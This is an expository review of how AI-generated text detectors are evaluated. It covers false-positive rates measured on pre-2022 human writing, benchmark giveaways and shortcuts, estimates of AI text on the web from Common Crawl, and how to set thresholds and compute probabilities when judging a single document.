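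*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and reported a false-positive rate of zero for both. A sample of 200 can't rule out a rate as high as 1.5%. RAID had also been public for about two years, so either company could have trained its detector on it.

Epoch AI used less standard material in a 2026 test, with 495 passages from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all with substantial work from before 2022. Developers are less likely to have trained on this exact material, but they could still have collected other work by the same writers, since Epoch AI chose people with a lot of freely available text. Originality.ai was the only detector that flagged any of the human passages.

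### Differences unrelated to authorship

*Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports that trained detectors do well on new text from the datasets they trained on but worse on other text, which suggests that they learn peculiarities of those datasets. The paper also reports that adding more datasets can encourage a detector to learn shortcuts, which are features that separate the classes in the training data but have little to do with who wrote the text. For example, if one dataset contains mostly human forum posts and another mostly machine-written news, a detector trained on both could do well by classifying all news as machine-written.

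Detectors can also use length as a shortcut. The human documents in RAID average 379 tokens, while the GPT-3 texts average 186. Dugan and colleagues left the length open because they wanted realistic prompts. This is reasonable for testing an existing detector, but a new detector trained on these texts could learn to label short texts as machine-generated.

Emi and Spero tried to remove formatting clues from their benchmark by standardizing spaces and quotation marks and deleting emojis. This can also remove real evidence. When Desai and colleagues had leading models explain which company's model had written a text, the explanations associated curly quotation marks with GPT and spaces around dashes with Claude. A researcher can keep such features only if the human texts still have their original formatting. If a database has converted every curly quotation mark in the human sample to a straight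 one, the detector will learn to treat the database's conversion as a sign of human writing.

### Giveaway phrases in DetectRL

Machine text often includes a chatbot's remarks to the person who prompted it. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, searched for such remarks in DetectRL, a popular benchmark with 56,000 machine texts from four models. They read a sample, then wrote search patterns for the giveaways they noticed. The patterns covered introductory phrases such as "Here is", refusals, instructions repeated from the prompt, words naming the task, and stray labels such as "[assistant]".

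| Model | Introductory phrases | Refusals | Texts with any giveaway | Share of the model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 13,261 | 448 | 13,796 | 98.5% |
| PaLM | 1,585 | 1,703 | 4,252 | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,352 | 27 | 1,990 | 14.2% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 6 | 287 | 2.1% |

Some matches are wrong because the patterns for task words include ordinary words such as "article" and "review". This affects ChatGPT's total most, since those patterns account for 264 of its 287 matches. They account for only eight of Claude Instant's matches, so this problem has little effect on the 98.5% figure.

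To test whether a detector would rely on these phrases, Dingfelder and Riess trained a neural network on the Claude texts and human texts. The network classified 99.9% of ordinary test texts correctly. They then added the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" to the beginning of 560 human texts. The network classified only 68 of these (12.1%) as human.

Dingfelder and Riess next deleted the refusals from the benchmark and cut sentences that contained other giveaways. A detector trained on the cleaned texts classified 544 of the 560 altered human texts (97.1%) as human. The original detector had therefore learned to treat the phrase as nearly conclusive. Relying on the phrase could also make the detector's sensitivity look too high, because anyone passing off a chatbot's abstract as their own would probably delete the first line.

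However, a detector trained on text containing the giveaways still learned other differences. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original scientific abstracts and another on the cleaned versions, then tested both on other kinds of writing and other models. The AUC was 0.878 with the original abstracts and 0.846 to 0.854 with the cleaned ones. Cleaning made the detector much harder to fool with a phrase, but no better on unfamiliar text. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, both detectors caught less than a fifth of the machine texts, so the 99.9% accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

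Dingfelder and Riess call these giveaways "contamination", a word also used for other problems. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) uses it for human edits or passages mixed into machine text. Neither usage refers to machine text in a human baseline, model exposure or detector overlap, so results about one of these problems don't carry over to the others.

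### Mirrors that copy human text

If a model has memorised a famous essay and the prompt supplies its title and first sentences, the mirror may reproduce parts of the original. The researcher would then label a person's words as machine-written.

In a test set, mirrors that copy human text make sensitivity look too low. If 2% of the mirrors were copies, a detector that classified every text correctly by its real author would appear to miss 2% of machine text. In a training set, the same wording would appear under both labels, which could teach the detector to flag well-known human prose.

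The risk is probably greatest for books. Emi and Spero took the books in their test set from Project Gutenberg, which contains many classics that appear all over the web. The risk should be much lower for ordinary reviews, which are rarely copied. Prompts that include an excerpt are riskier than prompts that give only a topic.

No published work seems to measure how often mirrors copy human text or how much this changes a detector's error rates. *RepreGuard* (2025) notes that nobody could tell text copied from the training data apart from human writing, but it tests its detector only on 2,000 human posts from a Reddit dataset released in 2025. On average, versions of the detector trained on different models' output classified 95.8% of the posts as human. *RepreGuard* concludes that memorisation doesn't affect the detector, but the test included no machine text, so it can't show what happens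 when a mirror copies human text.

Researchers can find most copies by searching each mirror for long runs of words that also appear in its source, excluding any words that were in the prompt. This would miss passages that the model copied from a different text.

### Prompted detectors on public benchmarks

A prompted detector needs no labelled training set, but the general-purpose model behind it may have trained on a public benchmark, possibly including the labels. This risk matters more now that prompted detectors work well. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

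Their full test combined 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing. After they removed documents that had unclear labels or that at least one model had failed to judge, 36,427 remained, of which 11,689 were fully human. To measure false positives, they excluded another 2,002 human documents, including everything not in English, since it might have been machine-translated, as well as machine-translated spam and old web excerpts to which someone had added AI-written summaries. This left 9,687 English documents.

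The best systems had false-positive rates close to zero on this cleaned set. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the documents, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten (0.10%). These counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs co-wrote the paper, and the company may have trained Pangram on some of the same public text.

Cleaning the data removed nearly all of the flags. Gemini 4 Carbon correctly classified 99.7% of the original 11,689 human documents, so it flagged about 35. All but one of these must have been among the 2,002 documents that Desai and colleagues excluded. If the flagged documents contained machine text, the flags were correct and so was the exclusion. If some were human writing in other languages, excluding them removed real errors. The near-zero error rates therefore apply only to carefully checked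 English text. Exclusion rules like these are safest when researchers set them before seeing what the detectors flag.

Desai and colleagues also tested four versions of the prompt with GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents. Asking for definitions, evidence and reasoning reduced the false-positive rate for AI ideas from 22.9% to 2.2%, but the rate for AI prose only from 3.4% to 3.3%. Picking the prompt that does best on a benchmark also fits the detector to that benchmark, although much less closely than training would.

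### Tests on newly published writing

Desai and colleagues ran only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the 200 new stories. Fifty were human stories published in October 2026. People wrote another 50 in their own words from a model's ideas, and the two models wrote the prose of the other 100. Opus 5.5's accuracy on prose was 98.7%, compared with 99.2% on the older fiction, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 96.5%, compared with 98.1%.

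Such small declines make it unlikely that the models relied mainly on memory of the benchmarks. But only 100 of the stories had human prose, far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The news test was larger. It used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on November 10 and 11, 2026, after the release of every model in the test. Nobody had verified who wrote them, so Desai and colleagues used the labels that Pangram 4.1 assigned, which were 812 human and 188 AI. Other models showed the same kind of rise as Gemini 4 Carbon:

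| Detector | Flagged among 9,687 cleaned human documents | Flagged among 812 new articles that Pangram labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% |

These increases are hard to interpret because Pangram makes mistakes too. It caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written documents in the main test. If it was equally sensitive here and never flagged human articles, it missed about six machine-written articles in addition to the 188 it caught. Those six could account for all four of Carbon's flags, but not for most of the roughly 28 from Opus 5.5.

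Light AI editing could explain some of the rest. The models were prompted to count AI-polished prose as AI prose, whereas Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. If an author used a chatbot to fix a few sentences, Pangram could therefore label the article human and Opus 5.5 could label it AI, and both would be correct by their own definitions. Some of the flags may also be real errors on recent human writing. Settling the question would require new articles written under observation.

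### Dates as a shortcut

A baseline of older writing can give a detector an unintended clue. If all the human texts are from before 2022 and many of the machine texts are newer, a trained detector can learn that "2018" suggests a human author. A prompted detector can reach the same conclusion by reasoning that no chatbot existed in 2018. Either would do well on the baseline for a reason that doesn't apply to new human writing.

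As mentioned earlier, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued this way, and its accuracy on machine prose with human ideas was 35.4% when it did, compared with 80.3% overall. That drop doesn't prove that dates caused the errors. Opus 5.5 may mention a date mainly when the prose offers few other clues, and it would often misjudge those texts anyway. Changing the years to 2026 tested the effect of dates directly. Of the 190 documents that Desai and colleagues altered, 76 were fully human, 40 were fully AI and 74 had human ideas in AI prose. They left the years in web addresses and arXiv identifiers alone. The full results were:

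| Detector | Verdicts on ideas that changed with the years | Changed on a simple rerun | Verdicts on prose that changed with the years | Changed on a simple rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

Dates rarely seem to decide the verdict for the first three models. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on them, and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%. For that model, a false-positive rate measured on old texts with their dates intact would be too low.

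The experiment tested only the years themselves. An article about the 2016 Olympics still describes those Games after someone changes the year, and the identifiers that Desai and colleagues left unchanged begin with the year and month of submission. The leading models could therefore still have recognized many of the documents as old, and the experiment can't show whether they would be equally accurate on human writing about current events.

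### Preparing the data

A researcher who wants to train or test a detector with a dated baseline can avoid most of these problems by preparing the data in the following order:

1. **Split by source document.** Assign each human document to the training or test set before generating any mirrors, and keep all its later versions in the same set. For emails, assign whole conversations. For blogs, assign whole sites or authors, so that the test includes unfamiliar writers.
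2. **Remove near copies.** Search for long runs of words that appear in both sets, such as a news agency story published by two newspapers, and delete the test copy. Compare the mirrors with their sources as well. Report results with and without the deleted texts, since removing them can also lower the measured sensitivity.
3. **Match dates across the classes.** Have the model keep the dates and events of the original when it writes a mirror. Then train a simple classifier that sees only the years, length and punctuation of each text. If its AUC is well above 0.5, check whether the difference comes from how the texts were collected before training the real detector.
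4. **Mask dates.** Replace years, dated web addresses and identifiers with the same placeholder in human and machine texts. For a prompted detector, compare the verdicts on masked and unmasked versions, and rerun the unmasked version to see how many verdicts change by chance. Masking can't hide references to events, so it doesn't replace the previous step.
5. **Hold back a private sample.** Keep some old writing that has never been online, and use it only after choosing the detector, prompt and threshold. If a detector flags none of 3,000 such texts, its false-positive rate on similar writing is probably below 0.1%. Send it to a commercial detector only if the company agrees not to train on it.

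## Measuring false positives on pre-2022 web pages

A detector's false-positive rate on essays or abstracts may not hold for web pages, which often mix prose with menus, product lists and advertising. Pre-2022 web crawls provide a more direct test, since people wrote nearly all of the text in them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this method to correct an estimate of how much of the web contains text that a language model wrote or edited.

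The study used all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. It sampled 20,000 domains from each crawl and took random pages from each domain, keeping those with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). This gave 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. The 30 crawls from before January 2022 are the control period, in which every page flagged as AI-generated counts as a false positive. The text comes from the stored crawl files, so backdated pages are not a problem.

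### Error rates on the control pages

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram, a trained detector that Pangram Labs has released for anyone to run, scored every page. Binoculars scored only pages that contained English. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human English text in a benchmark. Both detectors flagged more than that on old web pages:

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
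|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English-only, most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Bilingual (English and another language) | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, have many links from other well-linked sites. The sample deliberately includes extra pages from them, which raises the 4.5% figure. Weighting each centrality group's rate by the group's share of all eligible pages gives about 3.2%.

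Open Pangram's false positives clustered within particular sites. Visokay and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector reacts to site templates rather than to the writing. The benchmark may also have been too easy, because its human text came from the validation part of the EditLens dataset and Open Pangram was trained on another part of that dataset.

Bilingual pages made up about a quarter of the control pages containing English but about two-thirds of those Open Pangram flagged. Common Crawl's language label covers the whole page, so a "bilingual" page may be a German article with an English menu. The study scored bilingual pages at the English threshold, which may not suit them. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of them, so the problem seems specific to Open Pangram.

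These differences can distort comparisons between parts of the web. Open Pangram flagged 5.2% of pre-2022 .com pages and 2.2% of pre-2022 .edu pages, a gap that probably has nothing to do with AI. An investigator who applied one average false-positive rate to both would mistake part of that gap for a difference in AI use.

### Checking the flags with other detectors

Pre-2022 web pages work as a control only if few of them contain machine-generated text. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote some web text before 2022 but treat the amount as negligible. If they are wrong, the measured false-positive rate is too high and their estimates of later AI text are too low.

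To test the assumption, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, Pangram Labs' commercial detector, on 670 random pages from each of the 30 control crawls. It flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The result is more convincing because they counted "mixed" labels as flags. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI.

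Both detectors come from the same company, so the check is not fully independent. On the RAID benchmark, they tended to miss the same machine texts. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their prevalence estimate to avoid treating similar evidence as independent. The company gave the researchers free credits for the commercial detector, but they report that the company had no say in the research.

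The similarity is partly an advantage when the only goal is to check Open Pangram's flags. Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the RAID texts that Open Pangram had caught, so if many of the 1,593 pages flagged by Open Pangram had contained machine text like RAID's, Pangram 4 would have flagged most of those too. It flagged none, so its flag rate on pages like these is probably below 0.2%.

Shared training data is a more serious concern. Emi and Spero retrained an earlier Pangram detector on the old texts it had wrongly flagged. If the company did the same with web pages for Pangram 4, the detector may have learned to call old pages human, including any that a machine wrote. Xu and colleagues found that Pangram tends to rate text from base models as human, so Pangram 4 could also miss text from GPT-3, which was originally a base model. However, text that Open Pangram also misses does not raise Open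 Pangram's measured false-positive rate. The check is therefore good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were errors, but weaker evidence that the old crawls contain no machine text.

Binoculars is a more independent test because it comes from different developers and was not trained on labelled examples. If machine text were common in the control crawls, both detectors would tend to flag the same pages. They jointly flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated.

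The strength of this evidence depends on how well Binoculars works on web pages. On RAID, the two detectors jointly flagged 58% of the machine texts. At that rate, even if only 0.1% of the control pages were machine-written, they would add about 1,000 joint flags, which would be easy to see. But if Binoculars detects only 5% of machine text on the web, the same share of machine-written pages would add about 60, too few to distinguish from chance.

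### Correcting the flagged share

The correction uses the formula given earlier:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose that Open Pangram flags 25% of a collection of recent English pages. The 25% is invented, but the error rates in the table come from the study:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
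| 4.5% (old web pages) | 72.5% | 30.1% |
| 1% (benchmark text) | 72.5% | 33.6% |
| 4.5% (old web pages) | 89.9% | 24.0% |

Using the benchmark's false-positive rate instead of the one from pre-2022 web pages would add 3.5 percentage points to the estimate. Any machine-written text among those pages would have a smaller effect. If 1% of them were machine-written and Open Pangram detected 72.5% of those, its true false-positive rate would be about 3.8%, and the estimate would rise from 30.1% to 30.8%.

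The last row shows how testing a detector on a dataset it was trained on can bias a prevalence estimate. Visokay and colleagues first measured a sensitivity of 89.9% on fully AI-generated English text. Some of the test texts came from EditLens, where Open Pangram's results were nearly perfect because its developers had trained it on that dataset. Removing those texts reduced the measured sensitivity to 72.5%. Keeping them would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low in relative terms.

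Sensitivity is harder to measure in other languages. At the threshold for non-English text, Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of AI-generated texts. Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the same texts, which suggests that Open Pangram's low rate is due to the detector rather than the benchmark. The benchmark covers only some of the languages in the crawls, and its AI-generated texts come from models released around 2023.

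The formula can also give impossible results. If Open Pangram flagged 25% of recent bilingual pages, using its false-positive rate of 28.5% on old ones would give:

(25% − 28.5%) ÷ (72.5% − 28.5%) = −8%

A negative estimate can occur by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it probably means that the false-positive rate has changed, perhaps because popular sites have replaced their templates. Setting negative estimates to zero makes the average too high. Suppose 100 small groups of pages contain no AI text, and chance makes half of the estimates 2% and the other half −2%. The average is correctly zero, but setting the negative estimates to zero raises it to 1%.

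When the false-positive rate is high, even a positive estimate is sensitive to small errors in that rate. If the detector flagged 40% of bilingual pages, the formula would give a prevalence of 26.1% using a false-positive rate of 28.5%. If the current false-positive rate were actually 32%, the estimate would be 19.8%.

### What the Bayesian model adds

Visokay and colleagues replaced the simple formula with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the ranges using the data. It estimates prevalence and the detectors' error rates together. Pages of the same language category, length, domain type and centrality form a group, and each group has its own prevalence in each crawl. If θ is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the two detectors' sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates, the chance that both detectors flag a page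 is:

P(both flag) = θ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θ) × f₁ × f₂

Similar expressions cover pages that only one detector flags and pages that neither flags. The model estimates values that fit both the flags on all 5.1 million pages and the benchmark results. Its prevalence estimates can't be negative, and its estimates for groups with few pages also use data from similar groups. The final estimates weight each group by its share of eligible pages on the web, which corrects for the extra pages from central sites. Their intervals include uncertainty about the error rates.

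The formula assumes that the detectors make unrelated errors. The pre-2022 pages support this for human text, but on machine text the two detectors tended to miss the same documents. Visokay and colleagues expect the effect on the prevalence estimate to be small but have not measured it.

For August 2026, the model estimates that 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Estimates for some parts of the web were:

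| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| English-only | 32.8% |
| Bilingual | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Overall prevalence grew by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least central groups of sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages, accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

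The model allows for a little AI text from the start, whereas the control depends on every early flag being an error. The model's estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central the sites are. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Pangram 4's 2 flags in 20,100 pages. The overall estimate for December 2021 is about 1.9%, so up to about two points of the later 23.6% estimate may be leftover false positives. The 21.7-point increase since then is probably a better measure of how much AI text chatbots have added.

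The model's sensitivity figure for Open Pangram also differs from the benchmark result of 72.5%. For some groups of English pages, the model estimates that Open Pangram's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 97 percentage points in the control period, which implies a sensitivity of at least 97%. An estimated change after 2021 would reduce 97% to about 93%. The benchmark results ranged from 66% to 100% for text with any AI involvement, so the web pages themselves had a large influence on the model's estimate. In the invented example with 25% of pages flagged, using a sensitivity of 93% instead of 72.5% would lower the prevalence from 30.1% to 23.2%. Applying 72.5% directly to the study's own flags would therefore give a higher figure for English pages than the model does.

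Binoculars contributed little. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in the benchmarks, but the model estimates its sensitivity on web pages at 4.6% in the control period and roughly 18% afterwards. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars misses most AI text on the web or most of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. If Binoculars caught 73% of AI text and flagged 3% of human pages, an overlap of 8% to 13% would mean only about 7% to 14% of Open Pangram's flags were correct.

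Open Pangram's flags became much more common after ChatGPT's release, although the detector stayed the same, which makes it more likely that Binoculars is missing AI text. But Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 only on benchmarks and control pages, so their results can't confirm Open Pangram's recent flags. Running another developer's detector on the recently flagged pages would be a useful test.

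### Changes in the error rates after 2021

A false-positive rate measured on pages from 2019 to 2021 may be wrong for 2026 because language and site design change. The model therefore lets each detector's error rates shift once after the control period and then holds them constant. Its initial assumption is that small shifts are more likely than large ones. A typical shift would change a false-positive rate from 4.5% to either 2.8% or 7.2%, and a sensitivity from 72.5% to either 67% or 77%, but the data can lead to larger estimated shifts.

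Visokay and colleagues tried 16 other versions of the model on the full data, and another on a smaller pilot sample:

| Assumption | Estimated prevalence in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error rates shift once (the reported model) | 23.6% |
| Error rates shift once (14 other versions) | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Error rates never change | 27.7% |
| False-positive rates change gradually (pilot sample) | 9% to 22% |
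| Error rates shift once, but prevalence never changes | 5.2% |

The data rule out some of these assumptions. A model with fixed error rates fits the flags much worse than one in which the error rates can shift. A model with fixed prevalence fits worst, and it would imply that Open Pangram flags human English pages more often than AI ones.

Gradual change is the difficult case because it fitted the pilot data about as well as a single shift. When a detector flags more pages each year, either AI text is becoming more common or the detector is making more mistakes on human text. If 25% of pages are flagged and sensitivity is 72.5%, the prevalence of AI text is 30.1% with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, but 17.4% with a rate of 15%. The old crawls can only be used to measure the past false-positive rate.

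Visokay and colleagues therefore say that the 2026 level depends on assuming a single change in the false-positive rate. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is calculated as if that assumption holds, so it understates the uncertainty. It may also be too narrow because pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, which the model does not fully account for. Verified human-written web pages from 2026 would reduce the uncertainty most, because researchers could use them to measure the current false-positive rate directly.

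The estimates for pages with no English are less stable. They range from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions with a single shift, while the estimates for English-only pages stay between 32.2% and 33.6%. Only Open Pangram scored the pages with no English, so there is no second set of flags for the model to compare.

### Other estimates for the web

Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center used the same detector and archive but found a much lower share. They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls from January 2021 to July 2026, and Open Pangram flagged 10% of the pages in the last crawl. They did not correct this figure for detector errors. As a check, they ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. Both detectors showed AI text increasing over time. Pangram 3.3 flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, while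 Open Pangram flagged about 1%.

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, studied only articles and lists. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the study used a detector called Surfer and classified an article as AI-generated if Surfer rated no more than half of it as human-written. As a control, Graphite also tested articles published before ChatGPT, and Surfer flagged 4.2% of them. Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite's 2026 update found nearly half of English-language articles to be mainly AI-generated.

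| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 33% |
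| Graphite | English-language articles, 2026 update | Nearly half |

Detector errors explain only a small part of the gap between 10% and 33%. Correcting the Pew figure for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5% would raise it from 10% to 12.6%. The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, and found AI text on 30% of long pages but only 15% of the shortest ones they included. They estimate that Open Pangram would flag about 13% to 19% of all English pages if they had included short pages and skipped main-text extraction. They say this range brackets the Pew figure, but 10% is below it.

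Different thresholds probably explain some of the remaining difference. Bestvater and colleagues chose their threshold to match Pangram 3.3 and flagged about 1% of old pages. Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages with the same detector, so their threshold may make it easier to flag a page, although the two studies also prepared the text differently.

Pew's 10% and 35% figures are consistent because the 10% is the share of all crawled pages that contain signs of AI, while the 35% covers only pages published since ChatGPT's release. If the detector flags 1% of older pages, newer pages would have to make up about a quarter of the crawl to give an overall share of 10%. This estimate is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample.

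The share of AI text on the whole web can also keep rising after its share of new writing levels off. Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite found a roughly stable AI share among new articles from early 2025 to early 2026, while their own estimate for all pages grew faster than before. If half of new pages contain AI text and new pages gradually replace older human ones, the overall share will keep moving towards half.

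## Judging a single document against the baseline

If a document can be reliably dated to before the cut-off, that is strong evidence that a person wrote it, even if it sounds like a chatbot. If the document is newer, an investigator can only compare its style with older writing. This is much weaker evidence, because a new text can differ from old ones for reasons unrelated to AI, such as its subject, its genre or the writer's first language.

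### When the document is older than ChatGPT

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* is a guide by volunteers who look for undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia. It lists many signs of machine writing, but says editors can safely rule out AI for any text added before November 30, 2022, whatever its style. Some older passages do show the listed signs, which the guide attributes to coincidence in a very large encyclopedia.

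In a Wikipedia article, the relevant date is when the passage was added, because a single article can contain sentences from both 2009 and 2025. Who Wrote That? and WikiBlame search an article's history for the revision that introduced a passage. Wikipedia's servers record the date of each revision, so ordinary editors can't backdate one.

The guide's rule is slightly too strong, since translation software and GPT-3 writing tools existed before ChatGPT. But machine-written text was rare enough then that an old passage is probably human-written even if a good detector flags it. Suppose one old passage in 10,000 is machine-written, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If it flags an old passage, the probability that a machine wrote that passage is only about 32%.

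Wiki Education, which runs Wikipedia writing assignments for students, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it ran Pangram on 3,078 new articles its programs had produced since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release.

### Setting a threshold

To judge a newer document, an investigator needs a threshold, usually set by scoring a sample of pre-2023 human texts and choosing a level that only a small share of them exceed. Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno did this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They trained detectors on old *PNAS* abstracts and machine rewrites of those abstracts, then set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 5,000 other human abstracts.

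Stricter thresholds require larger samples. If a new human text comes from the same population as *n* reference texts, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all of them are ranked by score. The chance that it scores higher than every reference text is therefore:

1 ÷ (n + 1)

The lowest false-positive rate that can be targeted is 1% with 99 reference texts and 0.1% with 999. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) reports this limit in tests of a method that sets a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. Most of the default ranges contained fewer than 999 human texts, so the method never flagged anything in those ranges at a target rate of 0.1%.

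Even a sample well above the minimum can give an inaccurate threshold. Cui and colleagues set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 3,000 human texts, then tested those thresholds on 7,521 others. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of these, or 0.28%, 2.8 times the intended rate. The two samples had almost the same mix of genres, so a change in genre can't be the cause.

Chance may explain why a detector's false-positive rate is higher than its target. When a threshold is set on 3,000 human texts with a target of 0.1%, the few highest-scoring texts determine it. If the true false-positive rate at some threshold is 0.28%, a sample of 3,000 will still contain three or fewer texts above it about 3% of the time. In a study of 17 detectors, it is unsurprising for this to happen to one of them. An investigator should therefore report the false-positive rate from a second sample of human text,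 not the target rate.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between genres. Of the 21 texts that Fast-DetectGPT flagged, eight were among 1,000 poems, five were among 1,000 Reddit posts, and none were among 1,000 Wikipedia articles. The false positive rate for poems was therefore about 0.8%, eight times the target.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 to find the threshold for each of six genres that gave the largest difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. For Pangram, this threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 0.9994 for résumés, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured error rates on the passages they had used to choose the thresholds, which makes the rates look somewhat too low.

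Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then set the threshold to stay within that cap. The cap depends on how bad the institution judges a false accusation to be compared with a missed case. The sample must also be large enough to check the cap. Jabarian and Imas give 0.5% as an example of a strict cap, but their sample has only 100 restaurant reviews, so a single false flag among them would mean a rate of 1%.

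### One false flag in 5,000

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram at the company's own settings. Because they did not adjust its threshold, they could test it on all 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram flagged one as AI-generated, a false-positive rate of 0.02%.

The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. If the true rate were 0.11%, a sample of 5,000 would contain at most one flag only about 2.5% of the time, so higher rates are unlikely. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that Pangram had trained on some of these abstracts. The company's early training collection included 3 million scientific papers.

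Pangram's sensitivity was far less consistent. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to reduce human abstracts to key points and then expand those points into new abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect. Across all 23, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

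A detector's failure to flag a document is weak evidence that a person wrote it. If 10% of abstracts are Muse-Glimmer rewrites, an unflagged abstract still has about an 8% chance of being one. If GPT-5 had written the rewrites instead, the chance would be about 0.7%. An investigator rarely knows which model a suspect might have used.

One response is to run several detectors, each trained on a different model. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this with 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together they caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. If the detectors' errors had been independent, that figure would have been 20.6%. A teacher who tries free detectors until one flags an essay also raises the chance of a false positive with each attempt, usually without knowing the combined error rate.

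### From a flag to a probability

What matters to the person accused is the chance that a flagged text is human, which depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely machine authorship was before the test. If π is that earlier probability, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

P(machine | flag) = π × s ÷ [π × s + (1 − π) × f]

The table assumes a sensitivity of 95%:

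| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability of machine text if it was 10% before the flag | If it was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Pangram on *PNAS* abstracts | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| 0.11% | Upper end of that interval | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| 4.5% | Open Pangram on old English web pages | 70.1% | 17.6% |

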